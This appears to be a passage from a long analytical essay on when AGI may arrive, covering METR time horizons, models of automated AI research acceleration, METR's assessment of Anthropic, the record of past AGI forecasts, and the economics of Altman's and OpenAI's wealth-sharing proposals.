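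The horizons are much shorter at a higher success rate. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, that model's 50% horizon in late 2025 was 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models. It sometimes succeeded at longer tasks but was no more dependable at short ones. By May 2026, the best model METR had measured had an 80% horizon of just over three hours, about seven times as long, though METR had changed its set of tasks in between.

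METR's task set is now too easy for the strongest models. The January update raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, but a model that can do most of them fails too rarely to show where its limit lies. This was already a problem with Opus 4.5. Its estimated range extended past 20 hours, and METR attributed that upper figure to a lack of data. The best-known trend in the field has therefore become less certain just when interest in it is highest. Replacing the tasks is expensive, because timing a month-long task means paying a skilled person for a month.

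METR chose mostly software tasks because success is easy to define and an agent can test its own work. The trend is therefore strong evidence about programming and weaker evidence about other work, such as running a hospital ward for a day.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks on one scale, so that it can compare models that took different tests. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article, reports Epoch's estimate that progress has averaged 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The second rate is 17% higher, but the periods overlap and the versions differ, so this is at most a hint that progress has sped up.

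An average over many tests can also rise for years while one necessary ability does not improve. Morris, Altman and colleagues call this unevenness "jaggedness" in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026). The index also includes only abilities that someone has managed to turn into a scored test.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to testing generality. Astra's two scores on it, 62.7% and 99.9%, differed because of how the software around the model handled its memory, not because of the model itself. This supports the view that present methods are enough, since some apparent limits of language models turn out to be limits of the surrounding software, which engineers can fix without a scientific breakthrough. It is weaker evidence about jobs, because a game takes a person minutes or hours, while an employee's knowledge of a workplace builds up over years, and nobody has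 shown that better note-keeping can replace that knowledge.

### Work that a computer can check

The limited supply of human-written text is one reason to doubt that present methods will be enough. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 paper, has 22 authors, including Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. It cites an estimate that internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People will also struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them.

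Companies have got around this in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a model's own attempts. In biology, checking them takes real experiments, which are slow, costly and noisy. By Marcus's argument, this year's mathematical proofs are therefore weak evidence about how models will do at other kinds of work.

Chan and colleagues put AI research mostly on the easy side of this line. This matters because if present methods can produce a good AI researcher, it might then find the methods needed for the human abilities they can't produce directly. So AGI could still come early even if the 76% of respondents to the AAAI survey who doubted that scaling up would produce AGI are right.

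The weak point is that finding a new method may be the hardest part of research to check. Researchers can tell within hours whether a change makes a model 2% more accurate, but they may not know whether an odd idea deserves a year of work until the year is over. There is some evidence that AI can help a bit with finding new methods too. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were, in some situations, better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. In another experiment, an automated pipeline generated an idea, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review, though at a conference workshop, where standards can be laxer than in the main programme.

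### How strong the loop has to be

The argument for a feedback loop begins with how many AI systems a company could run as researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, the chips could do 20 million researcher-days of work every day, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for error. Leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate makes the large assumption that an expert-level AI researcher would need no more computing power than today's models.

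These AI researchers would then improve the software that runs them, so the same chips could support more or better researchers. Whether this gains speed or fizzles out depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labor. λ measures how much extra labor helps, and is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the software improves. Once AI does all the research, labor grows in proportion to software quality, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation gives the growth rate of A:

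(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ

The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. Progress speeds up by itself only while r is above 1, because the growth rate then rises as the software improves. If r is below 1, each improvement takes longer than the last.

Averaging historical estimates for three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. With λ = 0.8 instead, the first three doublings would take 4.5, 5.2 and 6.0 months, and progress would gradually slow.

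These figures deserve little confidence. The same arithmetic implies unlimited progress within about 19 months, which is impossible, and the paper acknowledges that such models break down at the extreme. In two of the three research areas, the 90% range for r extends well below 1 (to 0.73 and 0.38). The data also come from years when companies were adding chips very quickly, and some methods pay off only with a great deal of computing power, so r is probably lower when the number of chips is fixed. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's first stage of training. They also measure research labor by counting people who published papers, which could bias the estimate of r in either direction.

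Too little computing power could stop the loop even if r is above 1. If the experiments needed to test an idea must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion. Researchers extrapolate from small experiments, but it's unclear how well this works at the largest scales. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which the AI researcher Noam Brown imagines a company that employs the most brilliant people in the world but has a hundredth of the computing power. He thinks it would probably make less progress than companies do today. Time may also be a limit, because a large training run can take three months or more however clever the researchers are.

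An analysis led by Tom Cunningham of METR, published in July 2026, defines a threshold he calls self-sustaining acceleration, at which AI can keep progress speeding up with no growth in chips, human staff or any other outside input. Citing his work, Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains have not yet reached this threshold, though newer systems are probably approaching it. A company could be moving twice as fast as last year and still be far from the threshold if its progress would stall without next year's chips.

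### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about themselves

Both companies collect and publish their own figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic sorts its work on a six-step scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. On the fifth step AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise and correct it. According to Pistillo and colleagues, this step's share of Anthropic's AI research work rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. As of November, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged. Anthropic found no kind of research work that AI does entirely alone.

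Such shares are hard to convert into an estimate of speed. Anthropic has also reported that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. If that is typical, an infinitely fast model would shorten a session by only a fifth, while removing the wait could make it five times as fast. This suggests that people are now the slowest part of the process, and it gives the company a strong reason to reduce their role.

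More code doesn't necessarily mean more research, either. In a post giving a view that some of his colleagues reject, METR researcher Kwa tried to estimate from Anthropic's code output how much its research has sped up. Commenters suggested that work other than coding may be the bottleneck, and one reported that AI lets his team test product ideas faster, but the team finds good ones about as often as before.

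OpenAI announced in September that it had met its "research intern" goal, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warned that overall progress would probably lag behind its measurements of coding and experiments. It published a second *Research acceleration* report (2026) on 18 November. Between March and October, its agents' estimated rate of success without human help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rates differ widely by type of work:

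| Task | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may come from a change in which tasks researchers hand over to AI. The bottom rows of the table matter most for whether AI research can speed itself up. A system that usually can't build a training environment is not close to designing its own successor, even if it is useful for watching training runs.

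The report also gives a more modest measure of how much the agents help. OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. If six people with agents do the work of ten without them, the agents make a team about 1.7 times as productive. The true figure would be lower if a team's last few members add less than its first few. Either way, the gain is far smaller than the headline usage numbers, which show agents doing 11 times as much work per researcher as in May.

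Researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra's first stage of training credited people with all its central ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes a small change with GPT-6.2 Astra, when some researchers on that stage developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Those who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long. Others complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that needs careful checking, and TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take a lot of human correction.

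### METR's look inside Anthropic

The most useful evidence comes from METR, an outside group that spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It examined internal data on unreleased models' scores, computing budgets and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that progress was nearly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but this applies only to well-defined tasks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

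METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, having ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. On that estimate, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without the additional help from AI.

Employees gave much higher numbers in informal polls, where users of the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. But the higher and lower numbers can both be true. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work overall would go about twice as fast. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to remove nine tenths of the time it takes, including most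 of the time spent on the parts AI now does badly.

The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different analyses of the benchmarks give rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. METR added that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

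Sceptics can also point to the released models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, acknowledges that those models alone would fit a single jump when Anthropic brought out its Mythos model, with no change in the rate of progress before or after. Such a jump could come from one unusually large model and never happen again. The case for lasting acceleration therefore relies on unreleased models that outsiders can't test. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check.

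Still, this evidence is better than the companies' own. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The result also surprised Ryan Greenblatt, who has published his own AGI forecasts and had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi.

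The evidence is good enough to say that AI is now speeding up research at one leading company, Anthropic, probably by much more than most researchers assumed a year ago. It doesn't show that this speedup sustains itself. Anthropic's staff mostly use AI as an assistant, and METR's estimate covers a period when the company's supply of chips kept growing. METR saw nothing likely to block further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, having changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

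### What would settle it, and by when

McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would release its own analysis of how fast its AI is progressing within the coming weeks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the analysis will cover where the company stands against its safety policy. Anthropic will again be measuring itself, so the details it discloses will matter more than the headline number.

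By late 2027 the models that METR saw in private should be public or obsolete. If independent tests then show Anthropic's models improving at about twice the old rate for two years running, it will be very hard to argue that there was only a single jump. A return to the old rate would support Toby Ord and the forum post on METR's time horizons, which predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027 for much the same reason he does.

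Extending METR's trend since 2024 suggests that by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects that take people several months. Someone would first have to build a test of this, which should use questions with no published answers and have experienced researchers judge the results. If by then the best systems still can't finish a project that takes people a few weeks, progress will have fallen well short of the forecast. Success wouldn't show that AI can choose good projects, because people could have chosen them. A clearer sign that AI research is speeding itself up would be a new model whose builders say its main ideas came from AI.

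AI companies could already measure how much AI research speeds itself up, but outsiders can't. Chan and colleagues want governments to require the companies to report how they divide research spending between people, chips for experiments and chips for running automated researchers. With a few years of those figures, economists could estimate what happens to progress when labor grows and chips don't. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, which would allow a rougher test. If a company hands nearly all its research to AI and its models then improve no faster than before, something other than research labor is holding progress back, and the argument that AGI will arrive early loses its most important step.

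## How well past predictions of AGI have held up

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of the dates they gave have passed without it. Until AGI arrives, the only predictions that can be proven wrong are those that were too early. A prediction of AGI by 1985 failed in 1985, but a prediction of "not before 2060" can fail only if AGI arrives before then. If AGI arrives in 2030, most of the cautious predictions will be proven wrong at once.

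### Simon, Good and Minsky

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made the most famous failed prediction of AGI. He wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date the line to 1965, but *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) dates it to 1960. Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate how bold the prediction was, because Simon also expected humans to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as rough manual work and face-to-face services.

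That defense is only partly convincing. Comparative advantage means a person can keep a job a machine could do better, as long as the machine is even more useful elsewhere. So although Simon's forecast about employment was modest, he also made a bold forecast about what machines could do, which had failed by 1985 whichever of its two dates is used.

The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be able to take over the hardest problems in science by 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his earlier guess. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016.

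These men were not typical of their profession. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In 1972 Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. The 50 years ended in 2022, so about three in five respondents predicted it too early, and the rest could still be right.

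Researchers have not always predicted that AGI would arrive soon. Muehlhauser found only three predictions published from 1971 to 1992 in the main collection of dated forecasts. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said in more than 50 years and 41% said never (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*).

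Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of the 549 they invited replied. The median respondent gave machines a 10% chance of being able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075.

| Group | Replies | 50% year |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
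| Participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only the last 29 respondents were leading experts. But the year by which those experts gave AGI a 50% chance was only ten years later than the overall median, so counting them alone would not change the result much. It is too early to judge the poll's accuracy, because respondents gave AGI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, and its absence by then is consistent with that forecast. In 2024, AI Impacts' respondents gave 2042, almost the same year as the poll's overall median, for a harder definition of AGI.

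### Is AGI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the popular jokes that AI is always 15 to 25 years away and that people predict it will arrive just before they die. They used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if someone gave a range, and the year by which they put the chance at 50% if they gave probabilities.

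Armstrong and Sotala found some support for the joke that AI is always twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 (34%) put the arrival of AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. A date about twenty years off is convenient for researchers because it makes their work seem relevant but is unlikely to be proved wrong before they retire. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than non-experts at predicting when AI would arrive.

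The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake, though. As Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out, their public spreadsheet had no column for experts. They had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" instead of, say, a model or an argument. Some people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

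| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different. People who worked on AGI were twice as likely as AI researchers to predict it 10 to 25 years ahead, and half of the people outside the field expected it to take more than 75 years. Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, but he still thought every group except "others" favored dates 10 to 25 years ahead. The tendency is weak among AI researchers.

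The collection is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions in one version came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, or people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Those interviews supplied 23 predictions, about a third of the total, so the collection can't show much about what people have "always" said.

Surveys of researchers don't show AGI staying a fixed number of years away either. Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts date for HLMI was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. But 18 years is within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found suspicious, so the latest date may partly reflect the same habit.

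Their broader reason for distrusting the dates, which doesn't depend on the spreadsheet, is that experts develop good judgment when they get quick feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicts AGI in 25 years may never find out. Armstrong and Sotala also note that managers can schedule steady work fairly well, but nobody can schedule new insights. In 2012 they gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example, reasoning that a problem that old probably wasn't "right on the cusp of being solved". In November 2026 Levent Alpöge and Anthropic announced a proof. Even if mathematicians find a mistake in it, few people in 2012 would have guessed that a machine would be involved. If AGI needs a breakthrough, as about half the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought, predicted dates should have wide margins in both directions.

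### Do people predict AGI just before they die?

The joke that people predict a technology they hope for will arrive just before they die is known as the Maes–Garreau law. Pattie Maes of MIT noticed that some colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. In a 1993 talk, she compared the dates they gave for this with the years they would turn seventy, and the two matched. She didn't keep the data. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named the law after her and the journalist Joel Garreau in *The Maes-Garreau Point*. He also collected predictions himself and found that half fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming everyone lived to 100.

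Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions they collected. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the 30 years on either side of expected death, about one in six would have fallen in that window by chance, so the dates barely cluster there.

A second test is whether older people predict much shorter waits for AGI. If everyone expected to die at 80 and predicted AGI for that year, a 30-year-old would predict a 50-year wait and a 60-year-old a 20-year wait. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait, which is practically zero. So the law doesn't hold for human-level AI, at least in this collection of predictions. It could still hold for copying minds into computers, where the predictor has much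 more to gain from an early date.

A weaker version of the Maes-Garreau law, that people tend to predict AGI within their own lifetimes, is true partly because of age. Anyone under about 60 who says "twenty years" is predicting AGI within their lifetime, whatever they hope for. The strict law, that predicted dates fall near the end of the predictor's life, has failed, and AI Impacts takes this as evidence that wishful thinking isn't a large influence on the dates. That is fair evidence against the influence of a wish to live forever, but it doesn't rule out other wishes, such as the wish to work on something important.

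### Forecasts that people have scored

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) examined past forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead and found most of them too vague to score. Minsky's prediction was hedged with "may", so it could hardly have been proved wrong. Sarma and colleagues add that no AGI forecasts have yet resolved, which leaves no record from which to judge anyone's accuracy. People can only score shorter-range forecasts about particular tasks and tests, and assume that skill at those carries over to forecasting AGI.

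AI researchers' forecasts were too late for at least one task, writing simple Python code. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, they expected AI to manage it around 2027, and a year later they said 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, AI could arguably do it in 2023 and definitely by 2024.

The LEAP panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon went out of date even faster. When the eighth round opened on 20 April 2026, the horizon at 80% success was about an hour and a half. METR's 8 May measurement was just over three hours, so more than four fifths of the growth experts had expected by year-end appeared in under three weeks. If the horizon kept doubling every four months from there, it would reach about 12 hours by December, though METR may not be able to measure that reliably with its current tasks.

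In Todd's comparison of 18 months of forecasts, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would take six months took six to 18 months. He also found that his own forecasts from March 2025, which many readers had dismissed as hype, were too slow.

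AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) suggests that famous predictions have fared worse. By September it had graded five, and only one had come true, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site is unsigned and picks the most attention-grabbing claims, so its 20% success rate means little. The prediction that came true was about a contest, while three of the four that failed were about people's jobs. Two of those three may only have been late. Anthropic, whose chief executive made the prediction about code, now says that Claude writes more than 90% of the code the company merges.

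Another set of scored forecasts comes from a tournament that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. For each question, Prieto checked where the true value fell within the crowd's probability distribution. If the crowd is unbiased, the true values should fall evenly across the percentiles of its distributions.

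Across all 69 questions, the crowd's forecasts were not consistently too high or too low. But the crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, though that could be chance. Prieto doubts that all of these measures are informative about AI. The computing questions, for example, included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. The crowd was not very accurate, and about 30% of its forecasts did worse than spreading the probability evenly over the possible range.

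### Metaculus dates that moved later

Metaculus forecasters also predict when AGI will arrive, under a definition with four conditions, one of which involves robots. In 2020 they saw a 50% chance of AGI within about 50 years. By early 2025 their 50% date was around 2031, but a year later it had slipped to 2033, and their 25% date had slipped from 2027 to 2029. In February 2026 they therefore expected AGI to be about a year further away than they had a year earlier, although AI's benchmark scores had risen quickly in between. The AI Futures Project also moved its dates later at the end of 2025, then earlier again. By July 2026 Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed October 2032.

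A later date can be reasonable. Forecasters should change their dates only when progress differs from what they expected, so a large gain that everyone expected shouldn't move them. But Todd found that most forecasters were surprised by how fast AI improved, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The robot condition explains more, since robots have lagged behind language models and the definition can't be met until they catch up. 80,000 Hours also complains that the definition is too easy in one respect, because a system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The date may also shift just because different people take part.

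### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

LEAP's scenarios for 2030 show how hard it is to write a forecast that anyone can score later. The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress, and experts on average expected 28% of the panel to say that the slow scenario fitted best. The institute had described these shares as probabilities and has since corrected this, but critics also object to the scenarios themselves. Even in the slow one, AI does much of the work of research assistants, software engineers and travel agents, and occasionally finds new solutions to hard problems, so someone who expects less progress has no scenario to pick. The scenarios might also persuade people to expect at least this much progress.

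Defenders of the question reply that the slow scenario has AI doing some of the tasks in those jobs, not replacing the people who do them. They also point out that experts gave it a fairly small share, so most can't have thought it absurdly fast for the slowest option. The critics answer that this second argument would work for any result. If 95% had gone to the slow scenario, the defenders could have said that respondents had seen through the wording. One defender accepted that an option for even slower progress would have improved the question.

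The critics are right that the answers alone can't show how the wording affected them. The institute could measure this by offering a fourth scenario to a random half of the panel. The missing option matters less than it did in 2025, because AI agents already do some of what the slow scenario describes. A bigger problem is that careful readers disagree about whether that scenario describes assistants or replacements, so the panel will probably disagree in 2030 about whether it came true.

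### How far to correct the experts' dates

One response to the scored forecasts is to move the experts' dates earlier. AI could write simple Python code after 20–40% of the time researchers had expected. If the 18 years they expect to wait for HLMI shrank to the same proportion, it would arrive between 2028 and 2031. But this is a large extrapolation from one early success.

The other response is that benchmarks exaggerate progress toward AGI, because they are fixed targets that companies can train models to hit. Sarma and colleagues note that AI often reaches the top scores on leading benchmarks within two years of their release. Chess is the oldest example. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, and some of his colleagues believed that a machine that played great chess would have captured the core of human thought. The computer that beat the champion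 in 1997, 30 years late, could only play chess.

Both responses are probably partly right. AI has repeatedly passed particular tests sooner than experts predicted, and passing them has repeatedly changed less than people expected. The early passes are a reason to expect AGI sooner than the surveys suggest only if the tests resemble the work AGI would have to do. METR's tasks resemble that work more than chess did because they are pieces of real software work, but they still leave out most of what people do in a working year. It therefore seems reasonable on this evidence to move the 2042 date a few years earlier, but not to 2030.

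A forecast about a whole job would be a better test than another benchmark. In 2023 the median researcher gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033 and a 10% chance by 2043, according to 80,000 Hours. If AI can do that job by 2033, researchers will have seriously underestimated its progress at work as well as on tests. If it can't, despite near-perfect scores on every research benchmark, people who discount benchmarks will have the stronger argument.

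## What plans to share AGI's wealth ask people to believe

Nobody can say with much confidence when AGI will arrive, but AI companies and politicians are already proposing ways to share the wealth it would create. In his March 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything", Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed taxing companies and land and paying the money to every adult. OpenAI's April 2026 paper "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age" proposes a public wealth fund, a state-held investment fund that gives every citizen a stake in the returns. Both plans rest on the claim that AI is about to transform the economy, but Altman's depends on it less. His tax would pay people thousands of dollars a year even if AGI never came, while a fund built on shares donated by AI companies would pay almost nothing unless those companies became enormously more valuable.

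### Altman's tax on companies and land

Moore's law is the pattern of computer chips becoming twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman (2021) imagines the prices of housing, education, food and clothing also halving every two years, for decades. He reasons that labor is a large part of the cost of most goods and that AI will push the price of many kinds of labor toward zero. Cheap labor would help buyers but hurt people who live on wages, so he wants the government to tax capital instead of work.

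An "American Equity Fund" would collect two annual taxes. Companies above a certain valuation would pay 2.5% of their market value in newly issued shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would get an annual distribution of dollars and shares, but nobody could sell future distributions or borrow against them.

Each year's new shares would dilute the old ones, leaving a company's existing owners with about 97.5% of it after one payment and about 78% after ten. If the public kept every share it received, it would own about half of each large company after 27 years. Altman prefers this to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them abroad, whereas share prices are public.

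### How much of the payment depends on AI

Altman estimates that each adult would get about $13,500 a year within a decade. He assumes that the value of American companies ($50 trillion) and privately held land ($30 trillion) will double in ten years, then subtracts 15% because the tax would make these assets less attractive to own. A 2.5% tax on the remaining $136 trillion would raise $3.4 trillion a year, or $13,600 for each of 250 million adults.

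Surprisingly little of this comes from AI. Altman assumes company values will double because they have done so, on average, over the past century. He credits AI only with making land values rise somewhat faster than usual. The table first removes that extra rise in land values, then removes all growth.

| Assumption about the next ten years | Companies | Land | Payment per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
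| Both double (Altman) | $100 trillion | $60 trillion | $13,600 |
| Companies double, land rises by half | $100 trillion | $45 trillion | $12,325 |
| Companies double, land doesn't rise | $100 trillion | $30 trillion | $11,050 |
| Neither rises | $50 trillion | $30 trillion | $6,800 |

Without AI, then, the payment falls by 19% at most. Altman's assumption that the tax would lower prices by 15% is shakier than his growth rates. Suppose investors want a 7% return from a company that pays out 3.5% of its value each year and grows by 3.5%. A tax of 2.5% a year takes more than a third of that return. For new buyers to earn 7% again, the payout has to be 6% of the price, so the price has to fall by about 42%. If land fell as much, the payment would be about $9,300. Investors might accept lower returns, since they have to put their money somewhere, and then the fall would be smaller.

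Altman's timetable raises another problem, because to ease the transition, the full 2.5% rate would apply only once the economy had grown by 50% after the law passed. He notes that the last such increase, up to 2019, took 13 years, or about 3.2% a year. At that pace the economy would grow by only 37% in ten years, too little for the full rate. If the rate rose in step with the economy (he gives no schedule), it would be about 1.8% by then, and if land values had risen by half, each adult would get about $9,000. Paying the promised $13,500 within a decade would therefore take faster growth than before, but only about 4.1% a year.

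AI matters much more for what the money buys. If prices rose by 2.5% a year, $13,600 would buy what about $10,600 bought in 2021. If all prices halved every two years, as in the essay's slogan, it would buy what $435,000 bought. William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, discussed the essay with Altman at a seminar that GovAI published as *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022). Gale didn't take the slogan literally, but he thought it would be a massive change if half of the economy doubled its productivity every four years. If prices halved every four years for half of a household's spending and stayed the same for the rest, the payment would buy what about $23,000 bought in 2021.

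Even $13,600 would be an income floor rather than a replacement for a salary. According to Prospect, American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, and Altman's two taxes would raise a little over a quarter of that.

### OpenAI's fund and Altman's change of mind

OpenAI announced its 2026 paper in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), presenting it as a response to superintelligence and arguing that "incremental policy updates won't be enough". The paper proposes a four-day working week at full pay and higher taxes on capital gains for top earners, according to The Decoder. It also proposes a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. But the passage Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* leaves it to policymakers and AI companies to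 "determine how to best seed the Fund", so there is no starting sum from which to calculate a payment.

In June, Fortune (2026) reported that some industry sources expected AI companies to donate 1% to 5% of their shares. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would take 50% of their shares. OpenAI was then worth about $850 billion, so a 5% stake would have been worth $42.5 billion, or $170 for each American adult. A fund that paid out 4% of its value every year would give each adult less than $7 from that stake, or $68 from a 50% stake. The fund would need $85 trillion of assets to match the $13,600 in Altman's essay.

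OpenAI's fund could grow, and it could hold shares in many companies. But to raise people's incomes noticeably, it would need either a very large stake, acquired through a tax or bought with public money, or for its companies to become worth many times what they are now. People who expect AGI soon find the second possibility reasonable.

On 30 April 2026 Altman told Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, that he no longer believed as strongly as he once had in universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* adds that he still thought a fixed payment could be useful. He now wants collective ownership "that could be in compute [computing power] or in equities or something else", as Weeks quotes him.

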